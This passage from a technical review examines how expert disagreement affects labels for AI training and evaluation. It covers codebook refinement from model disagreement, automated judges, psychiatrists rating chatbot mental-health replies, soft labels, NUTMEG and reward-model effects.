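Developers can also have models label everything and ask experts only about the cases where the models disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, classifying what tutors say to students with labels for 29 kinds of teaching move and "none". Two education researchers had written a *codebook*, a guide that defines each label, and then spent six months improving it as they labelled transcripts.

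He and colleagues went back to the early version of the codebook. Six language models from different companies used it to label 6,595 remarks, and the researchers measured how widely the models' answers varied on each one. The score is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if they all give different labels. The two experts then contributed in three ways:

- They edited changes to the codebook that a language model had proposed.
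- They answered a language model's questions about how to tell similar labels apart.
- They each labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained their reasons, without seeing the models' answers. A language model then rewrote the codebook from the labels and explanations.

The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models use it to label 4,032 other remarks, then comparing the models' combined answers with the experts' consensus. For the first two methods, the table shows the best version.

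| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | F1 on the most disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% | 0.295 |
| Revised by a language model alone | none | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Experts edited proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 53.7% | 0.346 |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% | 0.526 |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% | 0.568 |
| Experts' own revision | about 300 hours | 57.8% | 0.429 |

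The experts' explanations of hard cases were far more useful than their edits to a model's text. Accuracy rose most on the labels with the most model disagreement, but F1 on the labels with the least also improved, from 0.660 to 0.727.

The comparison with six months of work is less impressive than it looks. The 300 hours include labelling the test data, which the experts had finished before they spent three hours on the disputed remarks. They had also written their own codebook for human readers. Because they did not revisit labels after reaching a consensus, their final codebook may contradict some earlier test labels. All three methods used disputed cases, so the experiment can't show whether 60 randomly chosen remarks per expert would have worked as well. It also covers only two experts and one project.

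This approach leaves the undisputed cases to the models, which can all be wrong together. In *CompOrca* (2026), one model judged five times whether each AI response had failed to comply with the user's request. A person checked 150 responses that the model had called noncompliant all five times and confirmed 130, so 13% of those labels were wrong. Repeated answers from one model share its biases, which is a good reason to use models from different companies, as He and colleagues did.

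*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) supports that choice for some tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model. On open-ended factual questions, a stronger model did better, probably because it had learned facts that the other model had not.

Unanimous labels can still be good enough for training. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of international accounting rules, found that training on 4,930 examples whose labels three models agreed on worked about as well as training on 1,616 human-labeled examples. Training on human labels gave slightly better results on rules that appeared in the training data, while training on the models' labels gave better results on new rules. None of the differences was clear, and the test included only 25 new rules.

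### Automated judges fitted to expert consensus

An automated judge replaces the experts once they have set the standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI builds such judges to evaluate chatbots' answers about the news. Senior practitioners first explain how they would assess real answers, and staff turn their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts then label a set of examples independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. Finally, developers adjust a language-model-based system until its labels match the consensus, and test it on held-out examples.

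The table shows the results on those held-out examples, about 100 to 160 per task. The judge's F1 is an average weighted by how common each label was.

| Task | Agreement between the two experts (alpha) | Judge's F1 against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited (six types) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a government controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
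| Direction of any political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The columns use different measures, so a judge that scores higher than the experts is not necessarily more consistent. F1 on the six source types falls to 0.75 when every type counts equally, which suggests that the judge is weaker on some of the rarer types.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build their own judges of source quality from a short task description. The expert-based judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's judge and 0.03 for Claude Code's. The researchers conclude that expert guidance supplies something a capable model lacks. But the agents had not seen the experts' definition of a bad source, which included commercial content and informal sources such as forum posts. A fairer test would give an agent the written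 standards but not the later adjustments.

Even the expert-based judge was much less reliable when it scored whole answers. Its scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores, though the other two judges did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16.

An automated judge can apply a standard to millions of answers, but it also repeats any mistake the experts shared. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets. When experts disagree deeply but reasonably, a larger group discusses the case and takes a majority vote if it can't agree. The judge then learns the majority's answer as the only correct one.

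## When experts disagree because their standards differ

Two experts can interpret a case in the same way, make no mistakes and still label it differently, because they disagree about what a good answer requires. Averaging their labels produces a compromise that depends on who was on the panel, not a closer estimate of a true label. Developers therefore need to know whether a disagreement comes from error or from different standards, and they often can't tell from the ratings alone.

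### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied how psychiatrists judge chatbots' replies to people with mental health problems. They wrote 90 messages that varied in severity and in how directly the user described the symptoms. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice ratings. They then rated the 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote each one.

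The table shows the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings (an intraclass correlation) and each psychiatrist's average.

| Factor | Reliability | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
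| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight reliabilities are poor by any usual standard. The widest gap was on boundaries, which covers how clearly a chatbot explains its limits and when it recommends professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 on this factor. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

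Jafari and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the three ratings of a reply were from their mean. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 give a distance of 0.44, and ratings of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. The average distance across replies was 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but the distance for replies about hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

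### What the psychiatrists said

After finishing the ratings, each psychiatrist gave a 45- to 60-minute interview. A looked first at whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally accepted replies that avoided harm. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat. C emphasised users' culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see.

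C gave a high score for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A gave a high score as long as the chatbot suggested professional help and did not present its reply as therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle. They doubt that more training or adjudication would help, because for them to agree, one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care. B said that there is no objective test for a good response.

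### Principle, rubric or scale

The evidence for different standards is strongest on boundaries, where C described a clear rule that would produce C's scores. But the rubric probably widened the gap. It defines a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that refers the user to a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C seems to have scored such replies by the missing disclaimer and A by the referral. If they had answered separate questions about the disclaimer and the referral, A and C might have given the same answers and disagreed only about how much a disclaimer matters.

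The harm scores fit the explanation less well. In the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores rate the replies as the safest. B rated them the most dangerous, and the safety-minded A was in between. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless interpret C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. If C had reversed the scale by mistake, the scores would reflect an error rather than a clinical philosophy.

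Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A constant gap between raters' scores can make alpha negative by itself. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is about −1, although neither rater ranks any reply above another. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together.

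Some of the psychiatrists may have consistently given higher ratings than others. Researchers can correct for a constant gap by subtracting each rater's average. The published averages limit how much this could improve reliability, because whole-number ratings with a given average must vary by at least a certain amount. Reliability could rise to at most about 0.31 for boundaries and 0.37 for either harm factor, which is still poor. Only empathy could improve greatly, to at most 0.75. Different averages therefore can't explain most of the disagreement about safety.

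The reliabilities for harm may also be low partly because most of the replies seem to have been fairly harmless.

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and acknowledge that they had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and a new rubric. The study shows that qualified psychiatrists can hold different views of what a chatbot must disclose, but it leaves unclear how much of the remaining disagreement was principled, partly because no psychiatrist rated the same reply twice.

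### How to tell standards from error

The table shows what developers could expect from four checks.

| Check | Careless errors | Different use of the scale | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the same cases again | Answers often change | Answers rarely change | Answers rarely change |
| Researchers subtract each expert's average | Disagreement remains | Disagreement mostly disappears | Disagreement often remains |
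| Experts explain their ratings | They notice their mistakes | They describe the case alike but choose different numbers | They name different requirements |
| Everyone applies one detailed rule | Disagreement remains | Agreement rises if the rule defines each number | Agreement rises, though opinions may not change |

The best way to avoid mistaking carelessness for a difference in standards is to have each expert judge the same cases more than once. In the breast biopsy project, for example, most of the disagreement over atypia looked like occasion noise, meaning that the same expert judged the same case differently at different times, so different standards could explain little of it. But repeated judgements may not reveal that an expert has misread the rubric, because the expert will probably misread it the same way each time.

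Experts' stated reasons are more convincing when they predict ratings, because people can invent reasons afterwards. The psychiatrists gave their interviews after they had finished rating. Jafari and colleagues have published the replies and ratings, so other researchers can easily check C's rule about disclaimers. If the rule explains C's scores, most of the few replies that C scored above 2 should remind the user that they are talking to an AI.

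### One rule or a record of views

When experts' standards differ, a project has to decide what its labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In *prescriptive* annotation, everyone applies one written standard, whether or not they agree with it. In *descriptive* annotation, people give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey. A social media company enforcing its content policy should choose prescriptive annotation, and a researcher studying opinions about hate speech should choose descriptive annotation.

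Under a prescriptive approach, disagreement shows that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. It may instead be what the project is meant to record if the approach is descriptive, in which case a low kappa is only weak evidence of poor labels.

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators.

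| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group was supposed to apply a common standard but agreed with one another no more than the people who gave personal opinions. The people running a project can therefore believe they are enforcing one rule when they are collecting opinions. This may have happened with the psychiatrists, whose rubric left open whether a referral could make up for a missing disclaimer.

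VERA-MH, developed by the company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial with 15 clinicians, in which two clinicians who rated the same conversation gave different answers 57% of the time. The researchers blamed limited training and unclear answer options. Mental health clinicians have since agreed much more closely under a more detailed rubric.

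For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians received more training and used a form with 30 specific items. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five safety dimensions. Alpha was 0.77, and any two clinicians disagreed on only 17% of ratings. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the test, reports similarly close agreement between clinicians and automated judges, and attributes it partly to the narrower questions and step-by-step structure.

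This high agreement weakens the case that experts can't rate such replies consistently, though the comparison with the psychiatrists is rough. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and received feedback between batches, and the conversations covered a wide range of risk. Their most common disagreement was also serious. In 63 of 229 cases, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The agreement shows that the clinicians could apply the rubric, but psychiatrists like A and C might not both endorse it.

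In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues for keeping annotators' differing answers in many cases. She prefers the term "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one answer can be right, while an ambiguous sentence may have two reasonable readings. Reducing these to one label removes the ambiguity from the data used to train and test models. She urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to test models against the full distribution of answers as well as the most common one. She also notes that most papers proposing methods for learning from varied labels still test those methods against single answers.

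Keeping every label means keeping the careless ones too, and Plank acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to separate mistakes from real variation. A chatbot also has to send a single reply, so even with a perfect record of experts' views, its developer must choose among them.

### Training on soft labels

Soft labels are the simplest way to keep the variation. With p_c as the share of experts who chose answer c and q_c as the model's probability for it, the usual loss is

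L = −Σ p_c log q_c

If two psychiatrists call a reply safe and one calls it unsafe, the soft label is 67% safe and 33% unsafe. A model that gives "safe" a 90% chance has a loss of −(0.667 × log 0.9 + 0.333 × log 0.1) = 0.84. A model that gives it 67% has a loss of 0.64, the lowest possible. With the majority label "safe" instead, the losses would be 0.11 and 0.41 respectively, and training would push the model towards certainty.

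A soft label doesn't record who gave each answer. If one of three experts votes "unsafe", the vote could be a slip, or that expert could be rejecting every reply without a disclaimer. The soft label is 33% either way, so developers also need to keep each expert's labels if they want to tell the two apart.

### Soft labels for volcanic earthquakes

Mitchinson and colleagues also used their volcano experts' judgements to make soft labels. The experts had rated each earthquake on four sliders, for cracking rock, moving fluid, hybrid and "other", from −1 (certainly not) to +1 (certainly). For each class, the method multiplies the experts' average score m_c by the reliability ρ_c of that average, with negative reliabilities set to zero. It then converts the results to probabilities:

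p_c = exp(ρ_c m_c / 0.3) / Σ exp(ρ_j m_j / 0.3)

The researchers chose the constant 0.3 because the probabilities were otherwise too even.

In one batch of earthquakes, the reliabilities were 0.90 for cracking rock, 0.19 for hybrid, 0.85 for moving fluid and 0.27 for "other". Suppose an earthquake in that batch had average scores of −0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.8, in the same order.

| Class | Probability without reliability weights | Probability with reliability weights |
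|---|---|---|
| Cracking rock | 4% | 9% |
| Hybrid | 75% | 39% |
| Moving fluid | 20% | 38% |
| Other | 1% | 14% |

The weights lower the probability of "hybrid" because experts rated that class inconsistently across the batch. This makes sense if they were guessing. But if they disagreed about the definition of "hybrid", as some probably did, the method treats a difference in definitions as uncertainty about the earthquake. Across all 80 earthquakes, no hybrid label had a probability above 50%.

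The method can also give probability to a class that every expert has ruled out. Multiplying a class's score by a reliability of zero makes the score neutral, although Mitchinson and colleagues say that such a class contributes nothing to the label. In another batch, "other" had a weight of zero. If every expert had ruled out "other" for an earthquake in that batch and given the other three classes average scores of 0.3, 0 and −0.2, "other" would still receive a probability of 20%. Removing the class would avoid this.

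Mitchinson and colleagues did not have enough data to train a model on these labels, so they couldn't test whether the weights improve predictions.

### Separating group differences from careless labels

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreement. Their model, also called NUTMEG, extends the idea behind Dawid and Skene's method by giving each case a separate true label for every group of annotators. Developers must say which group each annotator belongs to. The chance that an annotator gives a particular label is

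P(label) = θ × (1 if it is the group's answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × ξ(label)

Here θ is how often the annotator answers carefully, and ξ is how often they choose each label when they don't.

Suppose three people from group 1 call a comment harmless and two from group 2 call it offensive. Each person answers carefully 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two labels at random, so they give their group's answer 90% of the time. A model that assumes one true label for everybody gives a 90% probability that the comment is harmless and treats group 2's answers as mistakes. NUTMEG, which estimates a separate label for each group, gives a 99.9% probability that group 1 finds the comment harmless and a 98.8% probability that group 2 finds it offensive.

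In simulations with 150 annotators, NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's carefulness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes one true label. However, recovering the views of small groups takes many more labels. Five labels per case were enough to recover a group's views with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 were too few to match this when it made up 10%. With five randomly chosen annotators per case, about 59% of cases would have nobody from the 10% group.

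Models trained on NUTMEG's labels matched the groups' answers on real politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes or on every individual label. The method made no significant difference on offensiveness ratings. Ivey and colleagues think the groups did not differ systematically on that task.

NUTMEG could not have settled the question about the three psychiatrists. If each represents a separate school of thought, every group has one member, and any rating can be explained as that group's true answer. To tell a careless psychiatrist from an unusual one, the method would need several psychiatrists from each school, or at least repeated ratings.

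### What three experts can show

If two of three experts call a reply unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts who would agree runs from 9% to 99%. Estimating a share of 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 experts. Röttger and colleagues likewise say that a representative record of people's views needs dozens or hundreds of annotators per item.

Adding more cases doesn't solve this. The three psychiatrists rated 360 replies, enough to estimate how strict each of them is, but they are still a sample of only three from the profession. For boundaries, the mean of their three average ratings is 3.16, and a 95% interval for psychiatrists in general would run from 0.9 to 5.4, which is wider than the scale. Jafari and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for their reliabilities, but these seem to reflect only the choice of replies, not the choice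 of psychiatrists.

Three experts can still show that a standard is in dispute and identify the rule that divides them. A developer can then ask a larger panel about that rule directly, which takes much less work than having 80 people rate every reply.

### What a reward model learns from a split panel

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences. Annotators see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to give each reply a score, or reward, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high rewards. The standard formula for the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

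P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards.

Suppose annotators choose A 60% of the time. The best-fitting model has r_A − r_B = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. This result is consistent with two very different panels:

- *Random choices.* The replies are nearly equal, and every expert chooses A 60% of the time.
- *Opposite views.* Six experts in ten always want the disclaimer in reply A, and the other four always want the reply without it.

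The reward model learns the same gap from both panels, and the next stage of training magnifies it. The usual training objective multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(0.405/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. If β = 0.1 and the two replies start out equally likely, the trained chatbot produces A 98% of the time.

This does little harm with the first panel, because all the experts find the replies almost equally good, but 40% of the second panel would object to nearly every reply. The second panel's result also depends on who was hired. If its proportions were reversed, the chatbot would produce A only 2% of the time. Replacing the first panel with new experts who chose at random in the same way would change nothing.

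With three replies, strong views can cancel out completely. Suppose psychiatrist A ranks them X > Y > Z, B ranks them Y > Z > X, and C ranks them Z > X > Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The best-fitting reward model gives all three replies the same reward, as it would if the psychiatrists had chosen at random.

Developers can detect opposite views if they record who made each choice, because each expert's choices will follow a pattern. They could then train a separate reward output for each group of experts, much as Guan and colleagues did for eye doctors. They would still have to decide which output the chatbot should follow. Jafari and colleagues suggest choosing experts who suit the chatbot's purpose when it has a clear one, such as serving a crisis hotline, and sending the most disputed cases for human review.

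Random noise has a simpler effect. If 95% of experts prefer reply A to reply B but a fifth of the recorded choices are accidentally reversed, the recorded preference for A falls to 77% and the gap between the two replies' rewards shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21. A still gets the higher reward, but a model trained on limited data will get more close comparisons wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added errors to preference data for summaries and dialogue, and found that raising the error rate by 10 percentage points could lower a trained model's win rate by 30 percentage points.

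Those errors were artificial, and Jafari and colleagues did not train a model on their psychiatrists' ratings, so it is still uncertain how much principled disagreement among experts harms a real chatbot. A few experts could have a large influence because, as Jafari and colleagues point out, about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a language model to a specialised task.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

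HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots' answers to health questions. Physicians judged whether answers met specific criteria, such as recommending emergency care when necessary. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They said "yes" 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.38. The figures of 55% to 75% also given for their agreement appear to be F1 scores, which give more weight to the rarer "no" answers.

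Unlike the psychiatrists, these physicians differed little in overall strictness. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in their judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas don't separate the two in their analysis, so they overstate the noise when they describe all of it as noise that depends on the case. A kappa of 0.38 implies that real differences between answers, beyond those between criteria, account for about 22% of the variance and disagreement for about 60%.

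Physicians who are similarly strict may still apply different standards. One might insist on follow-up questions and another on clear warnings, and both could say "yes" equally often. Researchers can't distinguish this from carelessness using this data, because no physician judged the same case twice.

Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. A separate group of physicians had marked which questions lacked important information or were ambiguously worded. The judges split on 28.0% of cases based on those questions, compared with 13.4% when the uncertainty came from medicine itself and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Doctors can apparently agree on how to answer a question that medicine hasn't settled, but they agree less when they have to guess what the patient meant.

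Writing clearer questions would therefore help, but probably not much, since this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases would divide the physicians. Their best model using only text features had an AUC of 0.58, barely better than guessing, so a developer would still have to ask more than one physician to find the disputed cases.
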